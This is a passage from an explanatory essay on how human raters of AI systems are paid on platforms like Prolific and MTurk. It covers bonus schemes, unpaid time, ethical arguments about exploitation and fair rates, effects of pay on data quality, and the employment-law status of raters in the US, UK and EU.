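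Pay depended on luck as well as effort. Erlei and colleagues randomly assigned participants to markets with different numbers of bad AI systems, which were right only 15% of the time. In the worst market, nine of the ten systems were bad. A participant who delegated every decision to bad systems would have earned about £7.08 an hour on average.

Prolific would consider only the £6 base rate. If the median time had been 26 minutes instead of 25, that rate would have fallen to £5.77 and the team would have owed a top-up, even with average total pay well above the minimum. Under this rule, raters don't have to perform well to earn the minimum, though it may seem harsh on generous teams.

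Prolific also warns that performance bonuses can make participants nervous about their pay and encourage cheating. When an AI evaluation question has no correct answer, rewarding raters for agreeing with the majority gives them a reason to guess what others will prefer instead of giving their own opinion.

Erlei and colleagues made these calculations possible by reporting the base reward, the bonus rule, the average total and the time. If a paper gave only "£10.56 an hour", readers couldn't tell how much of the pay was guaranteed, so researchers should report the base reward and bonuses separately.

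### Automatic top-ups

Researchers could avoid much of this work if software corrected low pay for them. *Fair Work* (Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein, 2019) presents a script that does this for small online tasks. The requester adds one line of code to the task and chooses a minimum hourly wage. Workers report how long the task took, and the script combines their answers and pays everyone a bonus if the reward fell below that wage.

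Suppose a task pays $0.50 and the script estimates from workers' answers that it takes two and a half minutes. The pay is then $12 an hour. If the requester has chosen a minimum of $15 an hour, the script adds 12.5 cents per task.

Whiting and colleagues found that the script estimated the right payment more accurately than requesters did, and that workers' reported times were close to the observed times. According to Salminen and colleagues, underestimates led 68% of the requesters in that research to underpay. The analysis of Prolific studies from 2022 described earlier found that researchers there tended to overestimate. The difference may be partly because Prolific makes researchers enter a time and shows them the hourly rate before they publish.

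Workers can earn more by exaggerating how long a task took, as Salminen and colleagues note. Using the median reported time would give some protection. Suppose five workers report 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 minutes. If the slowest one claims an hour instead, the median is still 11 minutes. But if all five add two minutes, it rises to 13 and the pay goes up by 18%. Workers who share tips on a forum could easily do this. The close match between reported and observed times is reassuring, but workers may become less honest once they learn how the bonus works.

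Prolific records how long raters take, so they can't simply report a longer time. They can leave the page open, but one person doing this hardly changes the median and may run into the time limit. Unlike Fair Work, Prolific waits for the researcher to approve the top-up, which can delay payment.

A bonus based on the median time still leaves slow workers underpaid. Turkopticon's *Fair payment* suggests that requesters base bonuses on either the mean or the median time, in case a few workers are unusually slow. In the study of user profiles, the team would have had to add 40p per person to pay the UK minimum wage at the mean time, but nothing at the median time.

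### Time that nobody pays for

The rates above cover only the time between opening a study and finishing it. Raters also spend time looking for studies, reading listings, answering screening questions and starting tasks that they don't finish. The table shows how this extra time could affect a rater's hourly rate over an hour and a half on Prolific.

| Activity | Minutes | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for studies and reading listings | 15 | £0 |
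| Screened out of a study | 3 | £0.10 |
| Returned a study after the page crashed | 12 | £0 |
| Completed three 20-minute studies at £3 each | 60 | £9.00 |
| Total | 90 | £9.10 |

Each completed study paid £9 an hour, but the rater earned £6.07 an hour overall. If one of the three researchers had rejected the work, the rater would have earned £4.07 an hour.

The minimum payment for a screened-out rater is one minute's pay at Prolific's minimum hourly rate, so a five-minute screening questionnaire can pay as little as £1.20 an hour. Prolific also excludes timed-out submissions from a study's totals, so the slowest raters, who receive nothing, probably don't lower the hourly rate the researcher sees.

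The best measurements of unpaid time come from MTurk. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) uses data from 2,676 workers who installed a browser plugin that logged when they accepted, submitted or returned tasks. The plugin recorded 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017.

Hara and colleagues calculated hourly pay in three ways. They first added up the time between accepting each task and submitting or returning it, and got a median of $1.77 an hour per worker. This method counts some minutes twice, because workers often accepted several tasks at once to reserve them. Merging overlapping tasks raised the median to $2.11, and also counting gaps of up to a minute between tasks brought it to $1.99. By the first method, only about 4% of workers earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

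The average requester paid far more, $11.58 an hour, but this average weights all requesters equally, whether they posted one task or thousands. One requester had posted more than 400,000 of the recorded tasks. The median requester paid $4.57 an hour. Workers were therefore much less likely to find a well-paid task than one would expect from the average requester's rate.

Returned tasks were the largest source of unpaid time, taking up 45,778 of the 143,981 hours (32%) that workers spent on tasks. The true share may be lower, since the typical returned task lasted 28 seconds but the mean was over six minutes, which suggests that some workers left tasks open while they did something else. The plugin couldn't record why workers returned tasks.

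The researchers knew the outcome for fewer than a third of the tasks. Rejected work accounted for only 0.7% of the hours spent on those tasks, but workers may have returned tasks because they feared rejection. The gaps between tasks came to about 4,600 hours, but this excludes any search that lasted more than a minute.

*Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) looked at a wider range of unpaid activities, including finding good tasks, writing to requesters and managing payments. Its plugin tracked 100 MTurk workers across 40,903 tasks. They spent an estimated 33% of their working time on these activities, which lowered their median pay from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour. Prolific matches raters with studies in advance, so they may spend less time searching. But if a third of their time also went unpaid, a rate of £9 an hour would be worth £6, and a rate of £6 would be worth £4.

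### Working for a better record

New workers can also spend weeks on poorly paid tasks to qualify for better ones. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that MTurk requesters often required 5,000 or more approved tasks. People in several Reddit discussions gave times ranging from a month to a year for reaching 5,000, and the paper's estimate is the median, 2.25 months.

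The paper's abstract describes this as 2.25 months of full-time effort, but the calculation assumes 20 hours a week. That comes to nearly 200 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work. This estimate is rough because people who post about reaching a milestone may not be typical.

The paper also tested whether the requirement was necessary. More than 200 workers with different records completed each of two language tasks. Requesters could lower the threshold to 2,500 approved tasks without much loss of quality, although workers whose approval rate was below 99% consistently did worse. A short paid trial with a low threshold would let newcomers show they can do the work.

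Raters on Prolific can face a similar barrier. Erlei and colleagues, for example, admitted only people with an approval rate above 99%. If this rate is the share of reviewed submissions that researchers approved, a rater with one rejection needs 100 approvals to qualify. An unfair rejection early on could therefore make a new rater lose far more money than the unpaid reward.

### What raters on Prolific earn

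Recent data suggests that most people on Prolific earn a small supplement to their income. For *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, Adamo and Cantarella (2026) surveyed 1,632 active participants in Great Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Of these, 1,377 looked up their earnings in the platform's records for the last week they had worked on Prolific. They had completed an average of 13.4 studies that week and earned £22.01, or £1.64 per study. About 79% had a job outside the platform. This fits Haycraft Mee's statement that Prolific doesn't intend to be anyone's main source of income.

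The hourly rate is much less certain. The same people reported working an average of 9.45 hours that week, and dividing their average earnings of £22.01 by this gives £2.33 an hour. But at Prolific's minimum of £6 an hour, earning £22.01 would take less than four hours. Some of the remaining hours may have been spent searching and waiting. The survey asked about this time as well as time on tasks, but it is unclear from the paper whether the 9.45 hours include it. People may also have overestimated their hours, and a few very high answers could have raised the average considerably. The £2.33 is therefore too unreliable to use as an estimate of what people earn on Prolific, though it is a reason to measure unpaid time there.

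Participants' expectations give another rough indication of hourly pay. They expected to earn an average of £16.50 in a 2.25-hour session without breaks or waiting, which is about £7.33 an hour. They didn't always get as much work as they had hoped. They had expected to earn about £30 that week, over a third more than they did.

Many raters would like higher rates. Prolific workers surveyed in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) considered about $10.50 an hour acceptable for studies with several sessions, which is above Prolific's minimum but below its recommended rate.

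AI evaluation may pay better than the average study. Prolific recommends higher rates for experienced AI taskers and annotators, and for tasks that need coding skills or an advanced science degree. *Get paid to train cutting edge AI models*, an undated Prolific recruitment page, advertises an average of £15 an hour for AI studies. Another Prolific advert, *Help shape the future of AI*, offers £30 an hour to people who qualify through an assessment and, elsewhere in the advert, "from $50 per hour". Prolific doesn't explain in either advert how it arrived at these figures or whether they include unpaid time.

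Pay varies widely between evaluation studies. The team that asked people to rate a short story paid £1.25 for a median of 4.5 minutes, or £16.67 an hour. Erlei and colleagues guaranteed only £6 an hour. A rater could therefore earn more than the UK minimum wage in one study and less than half of it in another.

There appears to be no public measurement of raters' total weekly earnings from AI studies on Prolific. Prolific is best placed to provide one. It gave Adamo and Cantarella weekly averages of hours, hourly pay and completed tasks across all active participants, and could publish the same figures for AI work alone.

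## What would be a fair rate?

For an ordinary rating task, the most defensible minimum is the highest minimum wage in any country where the team recruits, paid to every rater for the time the task actually takes. This is a judgement, and many people who have thought about crowdwork would reject it. They disagree about the rate because they disagree about whether the money is a wage, compensation for a participant's time, a share of the ratings' value, or simply a price both parties accept.

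### Minimum wages and living wages

LaPlante and colleagues want researchers to pay at least the minimum wage where the researchers are based. They reason that most crowdworkers treat these tasks as work, do them for the money, and lack minimum-wage protection only because platforms classify them as contractors. In a 2015 survey they cite, 38% of American workers on MTurk said crowdwork was their main source of income. A professor who has to pay a student assistant the legal minimum has no obvious reason to pay a crowdworker less for the same job. The rule is also easy to apply, and it stops teams from saving money by recruiting in poorer countries.

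But basing the rate on where the researchers work makes pay depend on an irrelevant fact. A British team would owe a rater in Leeds £12.71 an hour, while a team in India could offer the same rater a small fraction of that. The rule protects raters only when the researchers work in the richer country.

Using the rater's local minimum wage, as the NeurIPS code does, avoids this problem. Someone who rates chatbots in Leeds then earns at least what a café in Leeds would have to pay. Local minimum wages also take some account of local prices, and the people who set them aren't the ones who want cheap ratings. But some legal minimums are extremely low. *Design Activism for Minimum Wage Crowd Work* (Mankar, Shah and Lease, 2017) used figures of $0.28 an hour for India and $7.25 for the United States, so a team could follow the rule and still pay an American rater about 26 times as much as an Indian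 one.

Mankar and colleagues also asked workers what they thought of such a rule. They posted an attractive task on MTurk, told everyone who opened it that they couldn't do it because it paid less than their local minimum wage, and paid them to comment on this policy. Among those with an opinion, 67% of Indians (31 of 46) supported the policy and 69% of Americans (121 of 176) opposed it. Opponents most often said that workers could decide for themselves what pay to accept.

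This doesn't show that the Americans considered low pay fair. The policy removed the task instead of raising its pay, and one worker complained about losing $5 that would have been acceptable. Americans also had more to lose, because a minimum of $7.25 rules out far more tasks than one of $0.28.

A living wage is based on what people need, regardless of what the law requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), the philosophers Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue that it is disrespectful to profit from people whose basic needs are unmet without making sure the deal meets those needs. On this view, a legal wage can still be too low. Critics reply that needs are a poor guide to the price of a single small purchase. In their view, a team that buys five minutes of rating doesn't owe the rater a day's living, just as someone who buys one apple doesn't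 owe the seller a day's living.

A team can answer this objection by setting an hourly living wage and paying raters in proportion to the minutes they work. But a rater earns a living wage this way only if all their working time is paid. If a third of it is unpaid, the team has to pay £21 per hour of rating for the rater to earn £14 per hour of work. Most people in the British survey of Prolific participants had another job, so some raters might need the money for rent while others spend it on extras such as holidays.

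### Compensation for time, or a share of the value?

In *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of payment in medical trials. Reimbursement covers expenses such as travel, compensation makes up for time and inconvenience, and an incentive is extra money meant only to persuade people to take part.

If pay is compensation for time, it shouldn't depend on the quality of the ratings. A careful rater who disagrees with everyone else has given up the same 20 minutes as the others, and so has one who accidentally fails an attention check. This is also the best argument for paying people who stop early.

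It is hard to decide how much to pay for an hour of a participant's time. If compensation matches what each person could have earned elsewhere, a lawyer gets more than a cleaner for the same ratings. If everyone gets the same rate, the team needs a benchmark, and the obvious one is a wage. Part of the justification for reimbursing and compensating participants is that they contribute to a social good, but this reason is weaker when they are comparing two drafts of a company's sales chatbot.

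Pay could instead depend on what raters bring to the study. In *How much should you pay research participants?*, Denison (2023) advises Prolific's customers to pay more for demanding tasks and hard-to-find participants. Turkopticon tells requesters to pay more when they require special knowledge or a long record of approved work. Higher pay is reasonable for a housing lawyer who checks a chatbot's advice on eviction, because the lawyer has trained for years and could charge for the same hour elsewhere.

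As a general rule, paying people what their contribution is worth conflicts with equal pay for equal work. Economists in the early 20th century defined exploitation as paying a worker less than their marginal product, which is what they add to the total. In a rating study, this amount falls quickly as raters are added. The standard error, which measures how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. Adding an eleventh rater to ten reduces it by 4.7%, whereas adding one to 300 reduces it by less than 0.2%. By this standard, raters who did identical work would deserve very different pay depending on the size of the study.

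A team could pay all raters the average value of the ratings, but it rarely knows what the ratings are worth before it has them. Expertise is a good reason to pay some raters more than the minimum, but a team can't use it to set the minimum.

### Can a deal that benefits both sides exploit?

Many economists, and many of the workers who wrote to Mankar and colleagues, would let informed adults work for whatever rate they accept. In *The Condition of the Turking Class*, the economist John Horton (2010) defends online work because it lets people in poor countries sell their labor to buyers in rich ones without leaving their families. He warns that well-meant rules could cost more than the small profit on each task and so eliminate the work.

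Horton also tested the claim that requesters routinely mistreat workers. In a survey of 200 people on MTurk, half were asked what share of employers in their home country treated workers honestly and fairly, and half were asked the same about requesters. The averages were 64% for employers and 69% for requesters, a difference that could be due to chance. Horton acknowledges that the most dissatisfied workers may already have left, and that people may be polite about requesters when a requester is asking. More than half of the usable answers came from the United States, so the survey provides little evidence about workers in poor countries. It also doesn't establish that pay is adequate, since a requester can be honest and still pay too little.

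Philosophers usually define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, which doesn't require leaving that person worse off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a seller charges a hiker lost in a desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker gains from the deal, since the alternative is death, but gains less than they would have at a fair price.

Suppose a team would pay up to £15 for an hour of ratings, and a rater with few other options would accept £3. Both gain at any rate in between. At £4, the rater gains £1 and the team gains £11. If that rate is unfair, the unequal split can't be the whole reason. In the hiker's case, someone who values survival at $1 million gets 99.9% of the benefit from the water and still seems to be the one who was exploited.

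Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book shaped much of this debate, instead defined a fair price as what people would pay in a competitive market where neither side took advantage of the other's ignorance or special vulnerability. By this test, a listing that says 10 minutes for a task that takes 20 is clearly unfair, because raters would have demanded more if they had known. Low pay alone is harder to condemn. If thousands of well-informed people compete to rate chatbots for £2 an hour, then £2 may be the competitive price. Wertheimer accepted that a price could be non-exploitative without being just. Richard, in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, points out that defenders of low wages rely on the same idea of exploitation as a price distorted by a defective market.

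Defenders of low pay also use what philosophers call the non-worseness claim. A team has no duty to run a study. If a badly paid study leaves raters better off than no study, and they freely agree to it, it is hard to see how running it could be morally worse than not running it. Joe Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, asks whether people who condemn consensual exploitation must conclude that we should leave others to suffer rather than exploit them. Avoiding that conclusion seems to require a surprisingly demanding view of what we owe to others.

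One response is to separate what the employer should do from what others should do about the employer's conduct. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) defends the view that a beneficial job can wrongfully exploit someone even if outsiders shouldn't prevent it. *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* (Johnston, Silberman and Woodcock) takes a similar position on MTurk. It opposes a boycott because that would hurt workers who need the income, and asks researchers to pay more instead.

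Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, accepts that unfair terms normally wrong a worker, but argues that valid consent overrides the wrong. People are generally entitled to rent out their labour. If rights exist to give people control over their lives, then someone with a right to fair terms can waive it. If rights exist to protect people's interests, an unfair job that leaves the worker better off still serves those interests more than no job. We also let adults agree to deals that are likely to harm them, such as buying cigarettes or lottery tickets. Ferguson concludes that exploitation is wrong only when something, such as fraud, has made the consent invalid.

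Even if Ferguson is right, many rating studies don't meet this condition. A rater who accepts £1.50 for 10 minutes hasn't agreed to work for 20, and few raters know how strictly a researcher will reject work.

If each rater can waive a claim to fair pay, the team can give its places to those who do, and the others have to waive it too or go without the work. The right then protects nobody, even though each person's consent may be valid. This is a good reason for a minimum that individuals can't waive, such as the one Prolific sets.

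Researchers who are free not to run a study can still have a duty to pay properly if they do. Ferguson doubts that people can have a right to fair terms when they have no right to a deal, but conditional duties of this kind are common. A landlord, for example, doesn't have to let a flat, but has to make it safe if someone moves in.

It may also be a mistake to judge fairness one transaction at a time. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) criticises philosophers for defining exploitation so narrowly that they ignore its social context. Underpaying a rater for one 50p task is a trivial wrong by itself. It matters more when the rater does hundreds of these tasks for different teams, has no employment protection and can't negotiate with any of the teams.

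### The same task in two countries

Suppose a British team pays two people to compare the same chatbot replies. One lives in Leeds, where a living wage is £14 an hour. The other lives in a city where prices are a third as high, the minimum wage is £2 an hour and a living wage is £4. These figures are invented.

| Standard | Rater in Leeds | Rater in the cheaper city |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage where the researchers are | £12.71 | £12.71 |
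| Minimum wage where the rater is | £12.71 | £2.00 |
| Local living wage | £14.00 | £4.00 |
| Whatever each rater accepts | Perhaps £6.00 | Perhaps £1.50 |
| Equal purchasing power, based on the British minimum | £12.71 | £4.24 |

On Prolific, the team couldn't pay either rater less than £6 an hour. Paying for the value of the data would favour equal pay if the raters' work is equally useful. Paying for time could support either equal or local rates, depending on whether the team values an hour the same for both raters or by local wages.

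The argument for equal purchasing power is that both raters give up an hour, so their pay should buy the same amount. At £12.71, the rater in the cheaper city could buy what would cost £38 in Leeds. That may look unfair to the rater in Leeds, but paying the other rater £4.24 doesn't help the one in Leeds, because the team keeps the £8.47 difference. Some things, such as laptops, also cost roughly the same in both places.

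Equal pay for equal work is the better principle here because the two raters do the same task for the same team. Its main disadvantage is that £12.71 an hour will attract far more interest in the cheaper city, and raters there could fill the study before many people in Leeds have seen it. The team can prevent this by reserving places for each country. Local rates give people a reason to fake their location, a risk that Mankar and colleagues mention in connection with internet addresses.

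As a compromise, Turkopticon recommends that requesters who recruit worldwide pay the same rate in every country, while those who recruit only in poorer countries may pay a fair local wage. A team could abuse this by splitting one project into a separate study for each country, so the reason for recruiting in a poorer country matters. A team that wants to know how Kenyans judge a Swahili chatbot needs Kenyan raters, and a local living wage is a defensible minimum for them. A team that chooses Kenya because raters there are cheap is doing something close to what medical researchers call "ethics dumping". *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* uses the term for running trials in poor settings, where small payments are very attractive, to keep costs down.

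### Can pay be too high?

Denison notes that some institutions set a maximum rate as well as a minimum, to avoid coercion. But an offer of money isn't coercion, because a person who turns it down is no worse off than before. The more serious worry is undue inducement, an offer so attractive that people misjudge the risks or accept ones they would otherwise refuse. Al and colleagues point out that people also use the term when a large payment tempts ineligible people to lie their way into a study, or is so hard to resist that people take part against their own wishes.

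The evidence that money makes people overlook risk is weak. Al and colleagues cite studies in which large incentives didn't change how people perceived a trial's risks, and one in which large payments made people more cautious. People may take high pay as a sign of danger, which would be a reasonable inference, since about a third of the research institutes in one survey considered expected risk when setting payments. However, *When money talks* describes the results on whether people do this as inconsistent. This research concerns medical trials, not chatbot ratings, but £4 seems unlikely to distort people's judgement more than the much larger sums paid in trials.

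There is better evidence that money leads some people to lie. Participants in medical trials have hidden their medical history to stay eligible, and a rater could falsely claim to be a nurse or conceal a past trauma. But Al and colleagues cite research suggesting that larger payments don't increase deception, so paying less may not prevent it.

They are more concerned about people who don't want to take part but do so because they need the money. They admit direct evidence is lacking, and suggest limiting incentives to €100 until there is more. They also worry that large incentives would mainly attract poor people, who would then bear most of the burdens of research. *Compensation for cures* takes the opposite view, that people who understand the risks don't need experts to decide how much money is too much for them.

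Lower pay is an odd way to fix either problem. A rater who needs £20 for the electricity bill still needs it if the reward falls to £10, and may have to do two studies instead of one. Badly paid studies also attract people who need money, since those with better options ignore them.

The €100 limit covers only incentives, which are paid on top of compensation for time and inconvenience. Almost everything a rater earns is such compensation, so even this cautious argument is no reason to pay less than a fair hourly rate.

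Concern about undue inducement therefore can't justify low pay for harmless ratings. Someone who compares answers about tenants' rights takes no serious risk that higher pay could lead them to overlook. The concern is more relevant to tasks such as provoking a chatbot into racist abuse. An ethics board should first decide whether such a task is acceptable at all, and then make sure that raters can skip items and still get paid. Lowering the pay for an approved task wouldn't make the work less distressing.

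### Does better pay produce better ratings?

Most experiments suggest that pay affects how much people do, and whether they stay, more than how well they work. Higher pay may therefore not improve data enough to justify the cost, as researchers sometimes hope it will.

Mason and Watts (2009) ran two experiments on MTurk in which people who were paid more did more work, but not better work. They suspected an anchoring effect. Workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus made no difference by itself, but when people did two tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the second bonus was bigger than the first and fell if it was smaller. A team that plans several studies with the same raters should therefore be careful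 about cutting the rate partway through.

In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021) varied the pay of 359 MTurk workers in a two-part study. Pay had no substantial effect on performance but strongly affected whether workers came back. Dropout ranged from 30% in the best-paid group to 82% in the worst-paid group.

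In *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023) randomly assigned 225 people on Prolific to an advertised rate of $7.25 or $14.50 an hour for two short learning tasks and a later questionnaire. About 40% of the lower-paid participants dropped out, compared with 23% of the higher-paid ones. Asking people to promise to finish, and explaining why it mattered, had no significant effect.

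Ritchey and colleagues also report that participants who actually earned more per hour were more accurate. But the correlation was weak (0.16, where 1 would be perfect) and barely significant, and it disappeared within each of the four groups. More of the lower-paid participants had left, so higher pay may have affected who remained in the study rather than how hard they tried.

Other results give more support to higher pay. Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, found that both the level and the structure of pay substantially affected MTurk respondents' effort and attention. The effect of pay may also depend on where workers live. Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015), in *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality*, compared workers in the United States and India and found that money was the main motivation for most. According to Ritchey and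 colleagues, earlier studies that raised pay to $10 an hour, from $4 in one case and $0.20 in another, got better data from participants in India but not from Americans. If this still holds, teams that pay less in poorer countries may be saving money where low pay harms their data most.

The type of task probably explains some of the disagreement. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) that bonuses for good work improve quality only when extra effort can improve the result. Extra effort helps when checking a long chatbot answer for mistakes, but probably not when choosing the funnier of two jokes. Ho and colleagues also suggest that workers already treat ordinary pay as a reward for quality, because they fear having their work rejected. That could hide the effect of higher pay in experiments, since even badly paid workers have a reason to be careful.

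Prolific recommends paying more to improve data quality, and Denison cites a 2017 study in which experienced MTurk workers said they gave better answers when they considered a study fair. Workers would be expected to say that, and Prolific benefits when researchers pay more because it charges a percentage of every reward. *Are We The Baddies?* (2025) argues that researchers who complain about bad data may be getting what they deserve, and that adequate pay shows participants that their answers matter. This is plausible, but the experiments don't consistently support it.

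Low pay can also distort a study by changing who takes part. *Dynamics and governance of crowd work* describes a survey in which about 20% of MTurk workers said they always or sometimes needed the income for basic needs. Workers later told the researchers that the survey had paid too little to attract professional crowdworkers, so the true figure was probably higher. A badly paid chatbot evaluation could similarly miss the most experienced raters, even if everyone who takes part answers carefully.

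### What higher pay costs a study

The evidence on how pay affects quality is too mixed to promise that higher pay will save money, so a team that raises pay on a fixed budget should expect fewer ratings. Suppose it has £1,200, before fees, for a 10-minute task in which each rater says which of two chatbots is better. The last column shows the margin of error. If raters were evenly divided, 95% of such samples would fall within that margin of a 50–50 split.

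| Hourly rate | Reward | Number of raters | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6.00 | £1.00 | 1,200 | ±2.8 percentage points |
| £9.00 | £1.50 | 800 | ±3.5 points |
| £12.00 | £2.00 | 600 | ±4.0 points |
| £12.71 | £2.12 | 566 | ±4.1 points |

Doubling the rate from £6 to £12 cuts the sample from 1,200 to 600. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so it grows by about 41%. Restoring the original precision would cost the team £2,400.

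The smaller sample often leads to the same conclusion. If 60% of raters prefer one chatbot, either sample is large enough to rule out an even split, while neither is large enough if only 52% do. The larger sample changes the conclusion only when the result is between about three and four points from an even split. A difference this small can matter to a company choosing between two versions of a popular product, but such a company can usually afford more raters.

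Raising pay from £6 to £12 an hour also means that 600 people lose the chance to earn £1, and defenders of low pay are right to count this as a loss. But raters as a group receive £1,200 either way, and at £12 an hour they earn it in 100 hours instead of 200, which leaves them the other 100 hours for something else.

A team can recover some of the precision by shortening the task. If it takes five minutes, £1 again works out at £12 an hour, and the budget covers 1,200 raters. The team should also check whether the study needs more raters. If they all judge answers to the same ten questions, doubling their number gives a more precise average for those questions, but little more information about how the chatbots would handle others. Adding questions takes the team some time but needn't increase the total pay, because it can divide them among the raters.

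Students and researchers without grants have the hardest choice. With £100, a student could recruit 100 people at £6 an hour or 50 at £12, with margins of error of about 10 and 14 percentage points. Both samples are too small to detect a modest preference, so underpaying the raters wouldn't solve the problem. The student would do better to pay 50 people properly and treat the result as a pilot.

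## What legal protection do raters have?

Most raters have no legal right to a minimum wage, because platforms treat them as self-employed and minimum-wage law mainly protects employees. A court can decide that a platform has classified someone wrongly, but that usually takes a lawsuit that costs far more than any single rating task pays. A 2024 EU law makes such claims easier to win, but few governments had implemented it by December 2026. A 2026 treaty would protect platform workers whatever their employment status, though only in countries that ratify it.

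### Employees and contractors in the United States

The federal minimum wage applies to employees. To decide who is an employee, American courts ask whether, as a matter of economic reality, the worker depends on the company for work or runs their own business. They weigh several factors, none of which is decisive alone. These include how much control the company has, what the worker has invested, how permanent the relationship is, how much skill the work takes, whether the work is central to the company's business, and whether the worker can make a profit or loss through good or bad decisions.

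A rater on Prolific looks self-employed because they choose which studies to take, can stop for a month without asking anyone, and work for dozens of research teams. But they can't negotiate the reward, invest in little beyond a computer, and can raise their hourly rate mainly by picking better studies or working faster, which makes them look less like someone running a business. The test also requires an employer. A team that buys 20 minutes of a stranger's time is an unlikely one, and Prolific can argue that it only introduces the two sides.

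California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. A contract annotation firm would struggle to prove the second condition, since it sells ratings. A marketplace could argue that its business is matching people with studies. California also exempts many occupations and some business arrangements from the test.

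Platform terms usually try to settle in advance whether workers are employees. MTurk's participation agreement, for example, described workers as independent contractors, not employees. A clause like this shows what the platform intended, but courts can look past it, because otherwise any employer could avoid the minimum wage by rewriting its contracts.

### Worker status in the United Kingdom

British law has a category between employee and self-employed, called "worker". A worker agrees to do work personally for someone who isn't a client or customer of the worker's own business. Workers are entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday, but not to redundancy pay or protection from unfair dismissal.

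In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were workers, although their contracts said otherwise. Uber set the fares and the terms, penalised drivers who turned down too many trips, used passengers' ratings to manage them, and kept drivers and passengers from dealing with each other directly.

Like Uber, Prolific writes the terms, requires raters to do the work themselves, and can suspend their accounts. But researchers set the pay, subject to Prolific's minimum, and raters can ignore as many studies as they like. A rater's claim would therefore be weaker than a driver's, though not hopeless.

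The Uber ruling also matters for unpaid waiting time. The court agreed that drivers were working whenever they were logged in to the app within their licensed area and ready to accept a trip. If the same reasoning applied to raters, some of the time they spend waiting for studies would count towards the minimum wage. But the court noted that the answer might differ for drivers who made themselves available to competing apps at the same time, and raters can easily keep several platforms open at once.

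### Between research ethics and labour law

Suppose an AI company asks 500 raters to pick the safer of two chatbot replies about self-harm, and uses the answers only to choose between two models. The Common Rule probably doesn't cover this study, because it is privately funded and the raters are arguably workers judging the replies rather than research subjects. If the raters are classed as self-employed, minimum-wage and workplace safety laws generally don't cover them either.

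| Rater | Independent ethics review | Right to a minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed participant in a university experiment on how chatbots change opinions | Usually | No |
| Self-employed rater comparing two products for a company | Often none | No |
| Contractor at an annotation firm | Often none | Only if the firm has misclassified them |
| Employee of an annotation firm | Often none | Yes |

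Kaushik and colleagues rely on labour law to protect crowdworkers who aren't research subjects, but a self-employed rater gets very little from it.

Data protection law covers raters in Europe whatever their employment status. Contract law lets a rater claim an unpaid reward, but few would hire a lawyer to recover £3.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024) helps people prove that they are employees and limits how platforms may use software to manage them.

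Under the directive, the law presumes an employment relationship only if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work. The platform then has to prove that the person is genuinely self-employed (European Labour Authority, 2025). This matters because the platform holds most of the evidence, such as how it ranks people and why it closes accounts. The European Commission estimates that platforms misclassify one in five of their workers as independent contractors, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, an article by two Human Rights Watch staff (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

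Each country still decides which facts trigger the presumption of employment. As Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* points out, the directive doesn't clearly determine which kinds of presumption would comply. A government could require so much initial proof of control that the presumption helps hardly anyone.

The directive covers work done entirely online, so it can apply to microtask platforms. To be covered, a platform must provide a service at least partly by electronic means and at a customer's request, organise paid work as an essential part of that service, and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Prolific appears to meet these conditions where its raters live in the EU, since it decides who sees which study and checks submissions automatically. Its best counterargument is probably that taking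 part in research isn't work, which is plausible for a psychology questionnaire but much less so for scoring 191 chatbot replies.

It is harder to say whether such a platform directs and controls its raters, and two of Europe's highest courts have reached different conclusions about similar work. In December 2020, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a man who checked product displays in shops and petrol stations through an app was an employee. He didn't have to accept any job, but the app rewarded people who took more jobs with access to better combinations of jobs, and he had completed 2,978 in 11 months. In April 2022, France's Court of Cassation ruled that people who did short paid tasks for the company Clic and Walk, such as photographing shops, were not its employees. They could turn down or abandon tasks, and the court didn't regard the company's refusal to pay for badly done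 work as the kind of sanction an employer imposes.

Prolific's rules on returns and unpaid work look more like the French case. But some researchers admit only people with near-perfect approval rates, which gives raters a reason to protect their records. The German court gave weight to such incentives.

### Decisions made by software

The directive's rules on automated management may help raters more than the presumption does, because most of those rules also protect the genuinely self-employed. Platforms must tell people about the automated systems that affect their work, let them contest decisions, and offer human review of significant ones, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Simet and Bacciarelli say that only a human can decide to suspend or fire someone.

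If the directive covers Prolific, the company might have to change some of its practices. For example, the temporary bans that can follow repeated authenticity flags would hardly satisfy a right to human review, because Prolific's support team can't lift them. Automatic bulk rejection of very fast submissions may also fall short of that right, although Prolific could argue that the researcher made the decision by switching the feature on.

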